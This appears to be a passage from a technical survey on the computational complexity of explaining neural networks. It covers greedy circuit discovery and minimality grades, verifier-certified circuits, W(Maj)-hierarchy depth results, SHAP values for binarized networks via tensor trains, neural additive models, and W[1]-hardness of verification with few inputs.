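In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, a method that automates circuit discovery by greedy pruning. It goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so changes the behaviour only slightly. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is unlikely to find minimal circuits, because it runs in polynomial time and finding them is NP-hard. They think it often gives interesting results because it is well suited to the easier problem of finding quasi-minimal circuits.

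This would explain several common complaints about circuit discovery. Circuits fail on new inputs because a polynomial-time method cannot check all inputs. They are too large because a quasi-minimal circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. Results also vary widely between tasks and settings.

The first step of the argument has a gap. The NP-hardness result is for minimal circuits within a size limit, which ACDC does not impose. The complexity of finding a minimal circuit of any size is open, so the running time alone does not show that greedy pruning must fail. The conclusion is still correct for a single greedy pass, which can end with $\{a,c\}$ on the example network even though $a$ alone is sufficient.

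The claim about quasi-minimal circuits also needs a qualification. Hadad and colleagues prove only that a greedy pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. When the pass first keeps a neuron, that neuron is a breaking point of the current circuit, but later removals can change this. Suppose that three hidden neurons $p$, $q$ and $r$ all have the value 1, and the network outputs 1 if $p+q-r-1\ge0$. A pass in this order goes as follows:

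- It keeps $p$, because the total without it is $1-1-1=-1$.
- It keeps $q$ for the same reason.
- It drops $r$, because the total without it is $1+1-1=1$.

The result is $\{p,q\}$, and either neuron alone is now sufficient. The circuit therefore has no breaking point, so it is not even quasi-minimal. A second pass would fix this by dropping one of the two neurons.

Greedy pruning often finds smaller circuits than the binary search because it tests every neuron. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments on a network that classifies handwritten digits, the binary search finished first but stopped at larger circuits, and some of the greedy circuits matched a lower bound on the smallest possible size. Greedy pruning therefore sometimes does more than solve the easier problem. The hardness results explain why it has no size guarantee, but they do not predict how oversized its circuits will be on a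 particular network.

Unfaithful circuits arise more directly, because a greedy pass checks each removal on a limited set of inputs. Small errors can also add up if the method compares each circuit with the previous one instead of the full network. The order of removal and the size of the effect the method tolerates cause some of the variation between runs.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues sort the kinds of minimality into four grades and match each with an algorithm. Their example network combines six components by exclusive-or, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute $x_1\oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$.

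| Grade | Guarantee | Example | Method | Most checks for 34 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing one known neuron breaks it | all six | binary search | 6 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single neuron breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ | repeated greedy passes | 595 |
| Minimal | removing any set of neurons breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ | one greedy pass, if monotone | 34 |
| Minimum | no sufficient circuit is smaller | $v_1$ | smallest hitting set, if monotone | about 17 billion |

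The first two methods work for any network if the empty circuit fails. The other two need monotonicity, meaning that adding neurons to a sufficient circuit always leaves it sufficient. Under monotonicity, finding a minimal circuit takes less computation than finding a locally minimal one, because a neuron that the pass had to keep remains necessary after later neurons are removed.

Whether monotonicity holds depends on what happens to the neurons outside the circuit. If the test sets them to 0, adding a neuron with a negative weight can make a passing circuit fail. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit to stay close to the network's output on every input in a region $Z$, while the neurons outside it take any values they could have on inputs in a region $Z'$ that contains $Z$. Adding a neuron to the circuit gives that neuron its true value, which was already one of the allowed values,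 so the larger circuit only has to pass some of the cases the smaller one already passed.

The proof also requires that if some neurons take their values from one input in $Z'$ and the rest from another, the combination occurs on a single input in $Z'$. Our four-neuron network fails this demanding requirement because $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so no input gives $a=1$ and $b=0$, even though each value occurs separately. Monotonicity may still hold when the condition fails, but it then needs a different proof. The guarantees for minimal and minimum circuits and the lower bounds on circuit size all depend on monotonicity.

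### Finding circuits with a verifier

A region contains infinitely many inputs, so an algorithm cannot test a circuit on all of them. Hadad and colleagues instead use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a condition throughout a region. Verifiers usually work on one network at a time, so the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with shared inputs. The verifier then checks whether the two scores for the correct class can differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

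A greedy pass makes one such check per component. The components are neurons in the digit network and filters in the other three, where a filter is a group of weights that detects one pattern across an image. The table compares this method with a greedy pass that tests only sampled inputs. Both methods set removed components to 0. Circuit sizes and times are averages.

| Task | Components | Sampled circuit | Certified circuit | Time for certified circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust |
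|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 10% |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 19% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 28% |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 47% |

Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit on every task. Some of the certified circuits don't simplify the network much. The one for aircraft taxiing keeps about 85% of the filters.

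Circuit size also depends heavily on the input region and the tolerance. For handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 increases the certified circuit from about 16 neurons to 29 out of 34, and the time from 10 minutes to 28. Loosening the tolerance from 0.5 to 3 reduces the circuit from 22 neurons to 12. A claim that a behaviour uses 16 neurons is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the region and the tolerance.

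Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits while letting the neurons outside them take any values that could occur on nearby inputs. For digits, the certified circuits had 17 neurons on average. Circuits found by setting the other neurons to 0 averaged 20, and only 58% of them passed the certified test. For photographs, the certified circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes to find.

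This test is weak when the region is small, because the replaced neurons then have nearly their original values. Reducing the allowed pixel change for digits from 0.01 to 0.005 shrinks the circuit from 17 neurons to 11. If no pixel change is allowed, replacing the neurons changes nothing, so even the empty circuit passes. In a later experiment that combined both kinds of test, the search returned an empty circuit for one image.

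That experiment also searched for minimum circuits in the digit network, one image at a time. The method checks each of the 6,579 sets of up to three neurons to see whether removing it breaks the network. With 14 checks running in parallel and a limit of 30 seconds each, this can take almost four hours for a single image. That is still far less time than checking all 17 billion sets would take, but sometimes the method gives only a lower bound on the size of a minimum circuit instead of finding one.

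### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

The largest of these networks has 72 components, and verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies to larger networks, including GPT-2 Small and the image classifier ResNet-101, by providing a different kind of guarantee. Its method certifies that small changes to the set of examples used to find a circuit would not change which components belong to it.

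The method repeatedly deletes a random part of the dataset and runs an existing discovery algorithm on what remains. Each run votes on whether a component belongs to the circuit. If neither answer has a large enough majority, the method leaves the component out as undecided.

Suppose each run deletes each example with 90% probability, and more than 91% of runs include a certain neuron. If someone changes five examples, all five are absent from a run with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. The changes can therefore affect at most 41% of runs, so more than half still include the neuron. The method estimates these percentages from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than certainty.

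The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on images unlike those used to find them, with up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 Small, they used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. The certificate does not guarantee these experimental improvements. An algorithm that always chose the same irrelevant neurons would pass the stability test, so a stable circuit needs a separate test of whether it reproduces the network's output.

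## Restricting a network's depth, width and connections

Designers who expect to explain a network's decisions can limit its depth, width or connections. A network with no hidden layer is a perceptron, for which polynomial time is enough to find both the smallest change to the input features that alters the decision and a smallest sufficient reason. A single hidden layer makes both queries hard, so any further effect of depth appears only in finer complexity classes. Limiting the width makes SHAP values easier to compute, at least in binarized networks. Giving each feature a separate subnetwork makes smallest sufficient reasons easier to find.

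### Majority circuits and the effect of depth

The W-hierarchy sorts problems by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. These gates match neurons poorly because a neuron compares a sum with a threshold, which a single AND or OR gate cannot generally do. *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014) describes the same difficulty with voting problems, where a proposal passes if more than half of the voters accept it. For such cases, Michael Fellows and colleagues proposed a variant called the W(Maj)-hierarchy. Its circuits consist only of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The same signal may enter a gate several times, which gives it more weight.

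The class W(Maj)[$t$] contains every problem that has an fpt-reduction to deciding, for a given number $k$ and a given majority circuit of constant depth and weft at most $t$, whether the circuit outputs 1 on some input with exactly $k$ ones. Weft is again the greatest number of large gates on any path.

Barceló and colleagues apply these classes to the smallest-change query, with the number of features that may change as the parameter. They prove that for every $t\ge1$, the query on networks with $3t+3$ layers is W(Maj)[$t$]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[$3t+7$]. They count layers of weights, so a network with 6 layers has five hidden layers. Three cases show what follows:

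| Layers | Hard for | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | W(Maj)[1] | W(Maj)[10] |
| 33 | W(Maj)[10] | W(Maj)[37] |
| 36 | W(Maj)[11] | W(Maj)[40] |

If W(Maj)[11] is strictly larger than W(Maj)[10], the query is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, because the 36-layer query is at least as hard as everything in W(Maj)[11] and the 6-layer query is in W(Maj)[10]. The theorem does not show that 33 layers are harder than 6, because both queries could lie in W(Maj)[10]. In general, the theorem separates $3t+3$ layers from $9t+27$. The proof also places the query for networks with one hidden layer in W(Maj)[6], which separates these networks from those with 24 layers.

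The hardness half of the proof turns a majority circuit into a network. Two ReLU neurons can do the work of one majority gate. If $s$ of a gate's three inputs are 1, then

$$\mathrm{relu}(s-1)-\mathrm{relu}(s-2)$$

is 0 for $s\le1$ and 1 for $s\ge2$. The next layer performs the subtraction through its weights, so each layer of gates needs only one layer of neurons. A majority circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, and switching on more inputs never turns its output off. Finding $k$ inputs that switch the circuit on is therefore the same as finding at most $k$ changes to the all-zeros input that change the network's output.

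The depth is $3t+3$ because small gates add depth but do not count towards the weft. Barceló and colleagues rewrite each connected group of small gates as two layers, with AND gates feeding into an OR gate, and then build those gates from majority gates. A path passes through at most $t$ large gates and $t+1$ such groups, so with one extra output gate the depth is $t+2(t+1)+1=3t+3$.

The other half turns a network into a majority circuit. Its first step replaces every ReLU neuron with neurons that output only 0 or 1. If a neuron's total $z$ is a whole number no greater than $S$, then

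$$\mathrm{relu}(z)=[z\ge1]+[z\ge2]+\dots+[z\ge S],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So $S$ threshold neurons replace one ReLU neuron, and a total of 3 switches on the first three of them.

The theorem assumes short weights because of this step. The number of digits in each weight and bias may grow at most logarithmically with the number of neurons, which keeps $S$ polynomial for any fixed number of layers. With longer weights, $S$ could be exponential in the number of digits. Networks with fixed-precision weights meet this condition, but the translation is still far from practical. For six layers of ten neurons, with whole-number weights and biases up to 5, the proof's bound on $S$ is $55^6$, or about 28 billion.

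The separation also assumes that the W(Maj)-hierarchy is strict, meaning that each level contains problems that the level below does not. This conjecture is separate from the conjecture that the W-hierarchy is strict (W[1] ≠ W[2], and so on). In 2014, *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* listed the relationship between the two hierarchies as an open question.

### Networks with one hidden layer

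Despite the depth theorem, shallow networks can still be hard to explain. The earlier reduction from Dominating Set shows that the smallest-change query is W[2]-hard even with one hidden layer and short weights. Neither the 6-layer query nor the 36-layer query has an FPT algorithm unless FPT = W[1].

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard with one hidden layer by adapting the Clique network they used for circuits. The vertices become the input features, all set to 1 in the input to explain, and the output is still 1 if at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons are active.

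A set of $k$ features is a sufficient reason only if the output stays 1 when all the other features are 0. Setting those features to 0 leaves only the edges inside the set active, so the set must be a clique. In the triangle $a,b,c$ with the tail $c,d,e$, fixing $a$, $b$ and $c$ keeps three edge neurons active, which is enough for $k=3$. Fixing $c$, $d$ and $e$ keeps only two active when $a$ and $b$ are 0.

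The network has three layers (including the input), one output and no weight above 1, and its largest bias depends only on $k$. The query is therefore W[1]-hard when parameterized by depth, number of outputs, largest weight, largest bias and explanation size combined. Even deciding whether the empty set is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete with one hidden layer, because one hidden neuron per clause is enough to evaluate a logical formula.

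Finding a reason close to the smallest size is also hard in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues use Dominating Set to show that, unless FPT = W[1], no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a constant factor of the smallest size. The network in their proof has two hidden layers, but the second only negates the first. Negative weights into the output neuron can do the same, so the result extends to one hidden layer.

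The query is also FPT when the parameter is the width of the largest layer, including the input layer. This result is limited because the parameter also bounds the number of features. A network with at most 20 neurons in any layer has at most 20 features, and trying every set of features with every completion takes at most about 3.5 billion runs of the network. The result does not apply to a network with many features and narrow hidden layers.

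The hardness of shallow networks is compatible with the depth theorem because the theorem ranks problems that are all unlikely to be FPT. If the hierarchy is strict, no fpt-reduction turns the 36-layer query into the 6-layer one. Such a reduction would efficiently replace every deep network with a shallow one while preserving the answer and keeping the number of changes bounded in terms of $k$. The lack of a reduction does not give a fast algorithm for the shallow network. The obvious method tries about $n^k$ combinations of changes for either network, and each run takes longer on the deeper one.

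### SHAP values for binarized networks

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz analyze separately how depth and width affect the complexity of computing SHAP values for binarized networks, whose connections all have weight $+1$ or $-1$.

| Parameter | Complexity of computing SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Depth | para-NP-hard |
| Width | XP |
| Width and largest threshold $R$ | FPT |

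The threshold $R$ comes from a simple way of describing a binarized neuron. An input matches its connection if it is on and the weight is $+1$, or if it is off and the weight is $-1$. The neuron is active if at least $R$ inputs match:

$$y=1\ \text{ if }\ \sum_i l_i\ge R,\qquad l_i=\begin{cases}x_i&\text{if } w_i=+1\\1-x_i&\text{if } w_i=-1.\end{cases}$$

This is a reified cardinality constraint, meaning that the variable $y$ records whether a condition on a count holds. If the inputs are $+1$ or $-1$, then $m$ matches among $n$ inputs give a total of $2m-n+b$, where $b$ is the bias. For a neuron that requires a positive total, $R$ is therefore the smallest whole number greater than $(n-b)/2$, which is 51 for 100 inputs and no bias.

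Marzouk, Bassan and Katz treat $R$ as a measure of sparsity. A neuron with few connections has a small $R$, unless it can never be active. But a small $R$ doesn't imply few connections, since a neuron with $R=1$ acts as an OR gate and can have any number of inputs.

The hardness result for depth holds even with one hidden layer. The proof starts from a logical formula whose clauses each contain three literals (variables or negated variables). Each clause has a hidden neuron with $R=1$, which is active if at least one of the clause's literals is true. The output neuron is active exactly when all the clause neurons are. The inputs with output 1 are therefore the formula's satisfying assignments. Counting them is #P-hard, and computing SHAP values for uniformly distributed inputs is at least as hard.

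Small thresholds do not help without a limit on width. Suppose each hidden neuron is instead active when all three literals in its clause are false ($R=3$), and the output is active when any hidden neuron is active ($R=1$). This network computes the negation of the formula, so counting is just as hard, even though the network has only one hidden layer and no threshold above 3.

### How a narrow network becomes a chain

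The positive results use tensor trains. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a model with $n$ yes-or-no features is a tensor with $n$ indices and $2^n$ entries. A tensor train represents such an array as a chain of matrices:

$$f(x)=a^{\top}A_1[x_1]\,A_2[x_2]\cdots A_n[x_n]\,b.$$

Each feature has one matrix for each of its values, and the input determines which matrix enters the product. The vectors $a$ and $b$ mark the starting state and the states that give output 1. The representation is compact if the matrices are small.

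Consider a network with three features and two hidden neurons:

- $h_1$ is active if at least two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1.
- $h_2$ is active if at least two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $1-x_3$ are 1.
- The output is 1 if both hidden neurons are active.

An algorithm can read the features one at a time and count the matches for each hidden neuron, stopping each count at 2 because further matches make no difference. The pair of counts has $3\times3=9$ possible values, so $9\times9$ matrices are enough. For example, if $x_1=1$, the first matrix moves the pair from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

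To find the average output when each feature is a fair coin flip, the algorithm uses the average of each feature's two matrices. The chain then gives the probability of each pair:

| Features read | Pairs of counts and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| none | $(0,0)$: 1 |
| $x_1$ | $(0,0)$: 1/2; $(1,1)$: 1/2 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | $(0,0)$: 1/4; $(1,1)$: 1/2; $(2,2)$: 1/4 |
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | $(1,0)$: 1/8; $(0,1)$: 1/8; $(2,1)$: 1/4; $(1,2)$: 1/4; $(2,2)$: 1/4 |

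Only $(2,2)$ gives output 1, so the average output is 1/4. The calculation takes one step per feature instead of one run per input.

The same chain gives $v(S)$, the average output when the features in $S$ are known. The algorithm uses the matrix for the actual value of each feature in $S$ and the averaged matrix for every other feature. For the input $(1,1,1)$, this gives $v(\{1\})=1/2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. The SHAP values are 3/8 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The value for $x_3$ is 0 because the network as a whole computes $x_1\wedge x_2$.

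Computing $v(S)$ separately for all $2^n$ sets would still be slow. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz avoid this by adding the feature to explain and the number of features in $S$ so far to the chain's state. These determine the Shapley weights, so one pass can add up the contributions of all the sets. These additions multiply the number of states by at most $n^2$.

Extra layers have little effect on the running time because the later layers receive only the pattern of active neurons in the first hidden layer. If that layer has $W$ neurons, the algorithm can run the rest of the network on all $2^W$ patterns and store the outputs in a table. In the example there are four patterns, and only one gives output 1. With this method, only the first hidden layer has to be narrow.

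The width matters because every neuron in that layer needs its own counter, and one feature can change all the counters at once. Each counter has $R+1$ values, so the chain may need $(R+1)^W$ states:

| Width $W$ | States for $R=2$ | States for $R=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2,601 |
| 5 | 243 | $3.5\times10^8$ |
| 10 | 59,049 | $1.2\times10^{17}$ |
| 20 | $3.5\times10^9$ | $1.4\times10^{34}$ |

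The threshold can be as large as the number of features. If only the width is a parameter, the number of states can therefore grow like $n^W$, which gives an XP algorithm. If $R$ is also a parameter, the number of states depends only on the parameters, so the algorithm is FPT. The XP result does not settle whether an FPT algorithm exists when width is the only parameter.

Limiting width helps here because the weights are simple. When the weights are arbitrary, computing SHAP values is #P-hard even for a perceptron, which has just one neuron. With such weights, the running total can take exponentially many values, and the chain would need a state for each.

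An ordinary binarized neuron with many inputs and a small bias is also unfavourable, since its $R$ is about half the number of inputs. Designers can keep the thresholds small during training, as Jia and Rinard did in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) to speed up verification. They also extended a logic solver to handle cardinality constraints directly. Such a solver can also check sufficient reasons by searching for a completion that changes the output. However, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the usual proof format for logic solvers does not support reified cardinality constraints. Without further tools, other programs cannot check the solver's result when it finds no such completion.

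### Input distributions and parallel computation

The results for binarized networks cover three classes of input distribution:

- **Independent features**, as in the example.
- **Finite datasets.** A dataset of $m$ examples becomes a chain with $m$ states, one for each example.
- **Tensor trains.** These include Markov chains, where each feature depends on the one before it, and hidden Markov models, where the features depend on an unobserved state that changes from one feature to the next.

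All three results concern the version of SHAP that draws the values of the missing features independently of the known ones. A tensor train can still represent dependence among the missing features.

The hardness proof for fixed depth uses the uniform distribution, which a small dataset cannot represent, but computing SHAP values is NP-hard even with a dataset of one example. The proof uses a network that outputs 1 exactly when a logical formula is true and an extra feature $y$ is 1. The example is all zeros, and the input to explain is all ones. Every assignment to the formula's variables then corresponds to some set $S$, so the SHAP value of $y$ is positive exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

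Chains also suit parallel computers, which can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs and finish in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Computing SHAP values for tensor trains is therefore in NC, the class of problems solvable in polylogarithmic time with polynomially many processors. The proof uses a number of processors proportional to $n^5$, before accounting for the size of the matrices, so 100 features would need roughly $10^{10}$. The result also applies to decision trees, weighted sums of trees and linear models without a threshold. It relies on the chain structure, since computing SHAP values for tensor networks with arbitrary connections is #P-hard.

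### A separate subnetwork for each feature

In a neural additive model (NAM), each feature has its own small neural network, and the model adds up their outputs:

$$f(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ \beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^n f_i(x_i)\ge0.$$

The subnetworks can be deep and wide, but no connections join subnetworks that process different features. This limits what the model can represent. For example, a NAM cannot output 1 exactly when two yes-or-no features differ, because its totals for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ have the same sum as its totals for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

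Bassan and colleagues showed in *Additive Models Explained* that finding a smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time for additive models when each feature has only a few possible values. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to continuous features. They require the output to stay the same when the features outside the reason move by a limited amount from their original values.

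For an input with output 1, a feature's importance is the most its subnetwork's output can fall when the feature varies within the allowed range. This generalizes the importance of a feature in a perceptron. If the model's total is 3.5 and the largest falls are 3, 2 and 1, leaving the second and third features open lowers the total by at most 3, so fixing the first feature is enough to keep the output at 1.

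The exact falls are hard to compute, so the algorithm works with bounds:

1. For each subnetwork, a verifier checks whether the output can go below a chosen value. A binary search narrows the bounds on the largest fall until the ranges for different features no longer overlap. The searches can run in parallel.
2. With the features in order of importance, a second binary search finds how many of the least important ones can stay open. Each step uses the verifier on the whole model.

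In the example, the first stage might place the falls in the ranges 2.6 to 3.2, 1.7 to 2.3 and 0.8 to 1.3. These ranges don't overlap, so they determine the order. But they put the combined fall for the second and third features between 2.5 and 3.6, which leaves open whether it exceeds 3.5, so the second stage has to check the whole model.

The result is a smallest reason because replacing a feature in a sufficient reason with a more important one always leaves it sufficient. The second stage needs about $\log_2 n$ checks of the full model. For general networks, standard methods can need $2^n$ checks to find a smallest reason, or $n$ to find a subset-minimal one.

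The first stage takes more checks when the falls are closer together, but for ReLU subnetworks the number is at most proportional to the size of the model's description. If a subnetwork's initial range is 10 and the gap to the nearest other feature is 0.01, about ten checks are enough. The advantage is that most checks involve a small network with a single input. Each check can still be NP-hard, so this is not a polynomial-time or FPT algorithm.

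In a neural additive model (NAM), unlike in a decision tree, ranking the features by importance makes it easy to choose the smallest reason, but checking that the reason is sufficient can still be hard.

Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with two greedy passes that use the same verifier but guarantee only subset-minimal reasons. One pass took the features in a fixed order, and the other in an order based on the model's sensitivity to each feature. The table gives the average size of the reasons and the average time to find one.

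| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The gain varies by dataset. On Breast Cancer, the new algorithm was about 18 times as fast and found reasons a quarter of the size. On CREDIT, the sensitivity order gave reasons almost as small but took three times as long. On FICO HELOC, the new algorithm was slower than both greedy passes but found much smaller reasons.

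People usually interpret NAMs by plotting each subnetwork's output at sampled values of its feature. To test how reliable this is, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The search then took five to seven seconds, but the verifier later confirmed only 31% of the reasons it found for CREDIT and 25% of those for FICO HELOC. The sampled reasons were also smaller on average than the smallest certified ones, because sampling can miss a narrow dip in a subnetwork's output. The certified reasons depend on the verifier, which may time out and works within numerical tolerances.

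Some queries remain hard despite the additive structure. With binary features, a NAM is equivalent to a perceptron, so counting completions and computing SHAP values for the final binary output remain #P-hard. SHAP values for the sum before the threshold are much easier to compute when the missing features are drawn independently of the known ones. Each feature's SHAP value is then its subnetwork's output minus that subnetwork's average output.

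## Restricting the inputs and the size of the weights

A model with few features is easy to explain if each feature is binary, however many neurons the model has. With real-valued features, checking a sufficient reason is probably not FPT in the number of features, even for networks with one hidden layer. Small weights make perceptrons easier to explain, but not MLPs in general. Considering only realistic inputs can make a query harder.

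### Yes-or-no features

Suppose a model has $n$ yes-or-no features, and an algorithm looks for a smallest sufficient reason by trying every set of features with every completion. A set of $s$ features leaves $n-s$ features open and so has $2^{n-s}$ completions. The total number of runs is

$$\sum_{s=0}^{n}\binom{n}{s}2^{n-s}=3^n.$$

The base is 3 because each feature is either fixed, open with value 0, or open with value 1. The size of the model affects only the time per run, so the query is FPT with $n$ as the parameter.

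The algorithm can avoid repeated runs by running the model once on each of the $2^n$ inputs and storing the outputs. Let $b(T)$ be true if changing only features in $T$ can alter the output. Then $b(T)$ is true if changing all of $T$ alters the output, or if $b(T\setminus\{i\})$ is true for some $i$ in $T$. Computing $b$ for the smallest sets first takes at most $n$ look-ups per set. A set $S$ is a sufficient reason exactly when $b$ is false for the set of features outside $S$.

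At a million runs per second, and ignoring the look-ups, the two methods take:

| Features | Every set and completion, $3^n$ | Stored outputs, $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 58 minutes | 1 second |
| 40 | 385,000 years | 13 days |

For 40 features, the stored table takes about 137 gigabytes even at one bit per set.

If each feature has $v$ possible values, the bound $3^n$ becomes $(v+1)^n$. The method is still FPT for $n$ and $v$ together. But if $v$ can grow with the input, as with incomes in whole dollars, it is only an XP algorithm for $n$. It does not work for real-valued features, which have infinitely many possible values.

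### Real-valued features and linear regions

With real-valued features, a sufficient reason must keep the output the same while every other feature varies over an interval, such as 0 to 1 or a narrow range around its original value. These intervals form a box, and checking the output over the whole box is a neural network verification problem. The fixed features only add constants to the first layer's sums, so the dimension $d$ of the problem is the number of free features.

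Testing the ends of each interval is not enough. Consider a network with two features between 0 and 1 that outputs 1 if

$$x_1-3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2)+6\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2-\tfrac12)\ge0.$$

With $x_1=1$, the total is 1 at both $x_2=0$ and $x_2=1$. At $x_2=1/2$ it is $-1/2$, so the value of $x_1$ is not a sufficient reason.

As $x_2$ rises, the total falls along one straight line and then rises along another. The intervals from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1 are linear regions, parts of the input space in which no neuron switches between active and inactive. The total is linear within each region, so its smallest value there is at an endpoint, and it is enough to test 0, 1/2 and 1.

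With $d$ free features, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a hyperplane, which is a point for $d=1$ and a line for $d=2$. A layer of $n$ neurons divides the space into at most

$$\binom n0+\binom n1+\dots+\binom nd$$

regions, which grows like $n^d$ for fixed $d$. For 100 neurons, this is 101 regions with one free feature, 5,051 with two, 166,751 with three and about $1.9\times10^{13}$ with ten. Within each region, linear programming finds the smallest total in polynomial time.

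Each later layer can divide every region again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists the regions after each hidden layer and then cuts them along the next layer's hyperplanes. For $\ell$ layers of weights and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer, it takes $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, times a polynomial in the input size, so verification is in XP when parameterized by $d$ and depth together. The algorithm works for any input set described by linear inequalities, including boxes.

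### Encoding a clique in a few real numbers

Froese and colleagues also prove that, with $d$ as the parameter, it is W[1]-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive total on some input, so the exponent probably has to grow with $d$. They reduce from Multicolored Clique, the W[1]-hard problem of finding a clique with one vertex of each colour in a graph whose vertices are coloured with $k$ colours.

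The network has one real input per colour, whose value selects a vertex. A single real input can select among thousands of vertices, not just the two that a yes-or-no feature allows.

Each vertex has a whole-number label $w$, and three neurons produce a narrow spike at that label:

$$\mathrm{relu}(8(x-w)+1)-\mathrm{relu}(16(x-w))+\mathrm{relu}(8(x-w)-1).$$

This is 1 at $x=w$ and 0 if $x$ is at least 1/8 away. Each edge has a similar spike, twice as wide, that depends on the sum of two inputs and is centred on the sum of the labels of the edge's endpoints. The labels come from a Sidon set, in which all pairwise sums are different, so each edge's spike has a different centre. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 form such a set.

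Suppose the red vertices have labels 1 and 2, the blue ones 4 and 8, and the green ones 13 and 21. The edges join 1 to 4, 1 to 13, 4 to 13, and 2 to 8. Two of the possible inputs give:

| Input | Vertex spikes | Edge spikes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,4,13)$ | 3 | 3, at the sums 5, 14 and 17 | 6 |
| $(2,8,13)$ | 3 | 1, at the sum 10 | 4 |

The output neuron subtracts 5, so only the clique gives a positive total. Inputs between the labels cannot produce a false positive. A sum above 5 requires a positive spike for every colour and every pair of colours. Each input is then within 1/8 of a label, so each sum of two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of two labels, and the edge spike at that sum is positive only if the graph has the corresponding edge. In general, the network subtracts $k+k(k-1)/2-1$. Its input dimension is $k$, so an FPT algorithm for verification would make Clique FPT.

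Sufficient reasons require a box, and the same hardness holds on the box $[0,|V|^3]^d$ because all the labels are at most $|V|^3$, where $|V|$ is the number of vertices. On the all-zeros input, every spike is 0 and the total is negative. If the network subtracts an extra 1/2 to avoid ties, the empty set is a sufficient reason for this output over the box exactly when the graph has no clique with one vertex of each colour. Checking a sufficient reason is therefore coW[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of free features. The box can also extend equally far in the negative direction, which puts the all-zeros input at its centre, and rescaling the inputs can make the box as small as we like.

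For networks with one hidden layer, the enumeration takes about $n^d$ steps. Froese and colleagues show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm takes $f(d)\cdot N^{o(d)}$ steps, where $N$ is the size of the whole input. OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms for 3-SAT have refuted the hypothesis, so this bound is no longer established. But their reduction still shows that such an algorithm would solve Clique in time $f(k)\cdot n^{o(k)}$, far faster than trying every set of $k$ vertices. Even with the hypothesis, the bound allowed a constant-factor improvement in the exponent, such as $n^{d/2}$.

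### Other questions about networks with few inputs

The same construction, with modifications, settles other questions. One concerns the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the total can change as the input changes. Dividing the size of the current total by this constant gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the decision. With the number of inputs as the parameter, the results are:

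| Question | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the total positive on some input? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Does the total take every real value? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Is the Lipschitz constant at least $L$? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Is the total nonzero on some input? | polynomial | W[1]-hard |
| Do two inputs give identical outputs? | FPT | W[1]-hard |

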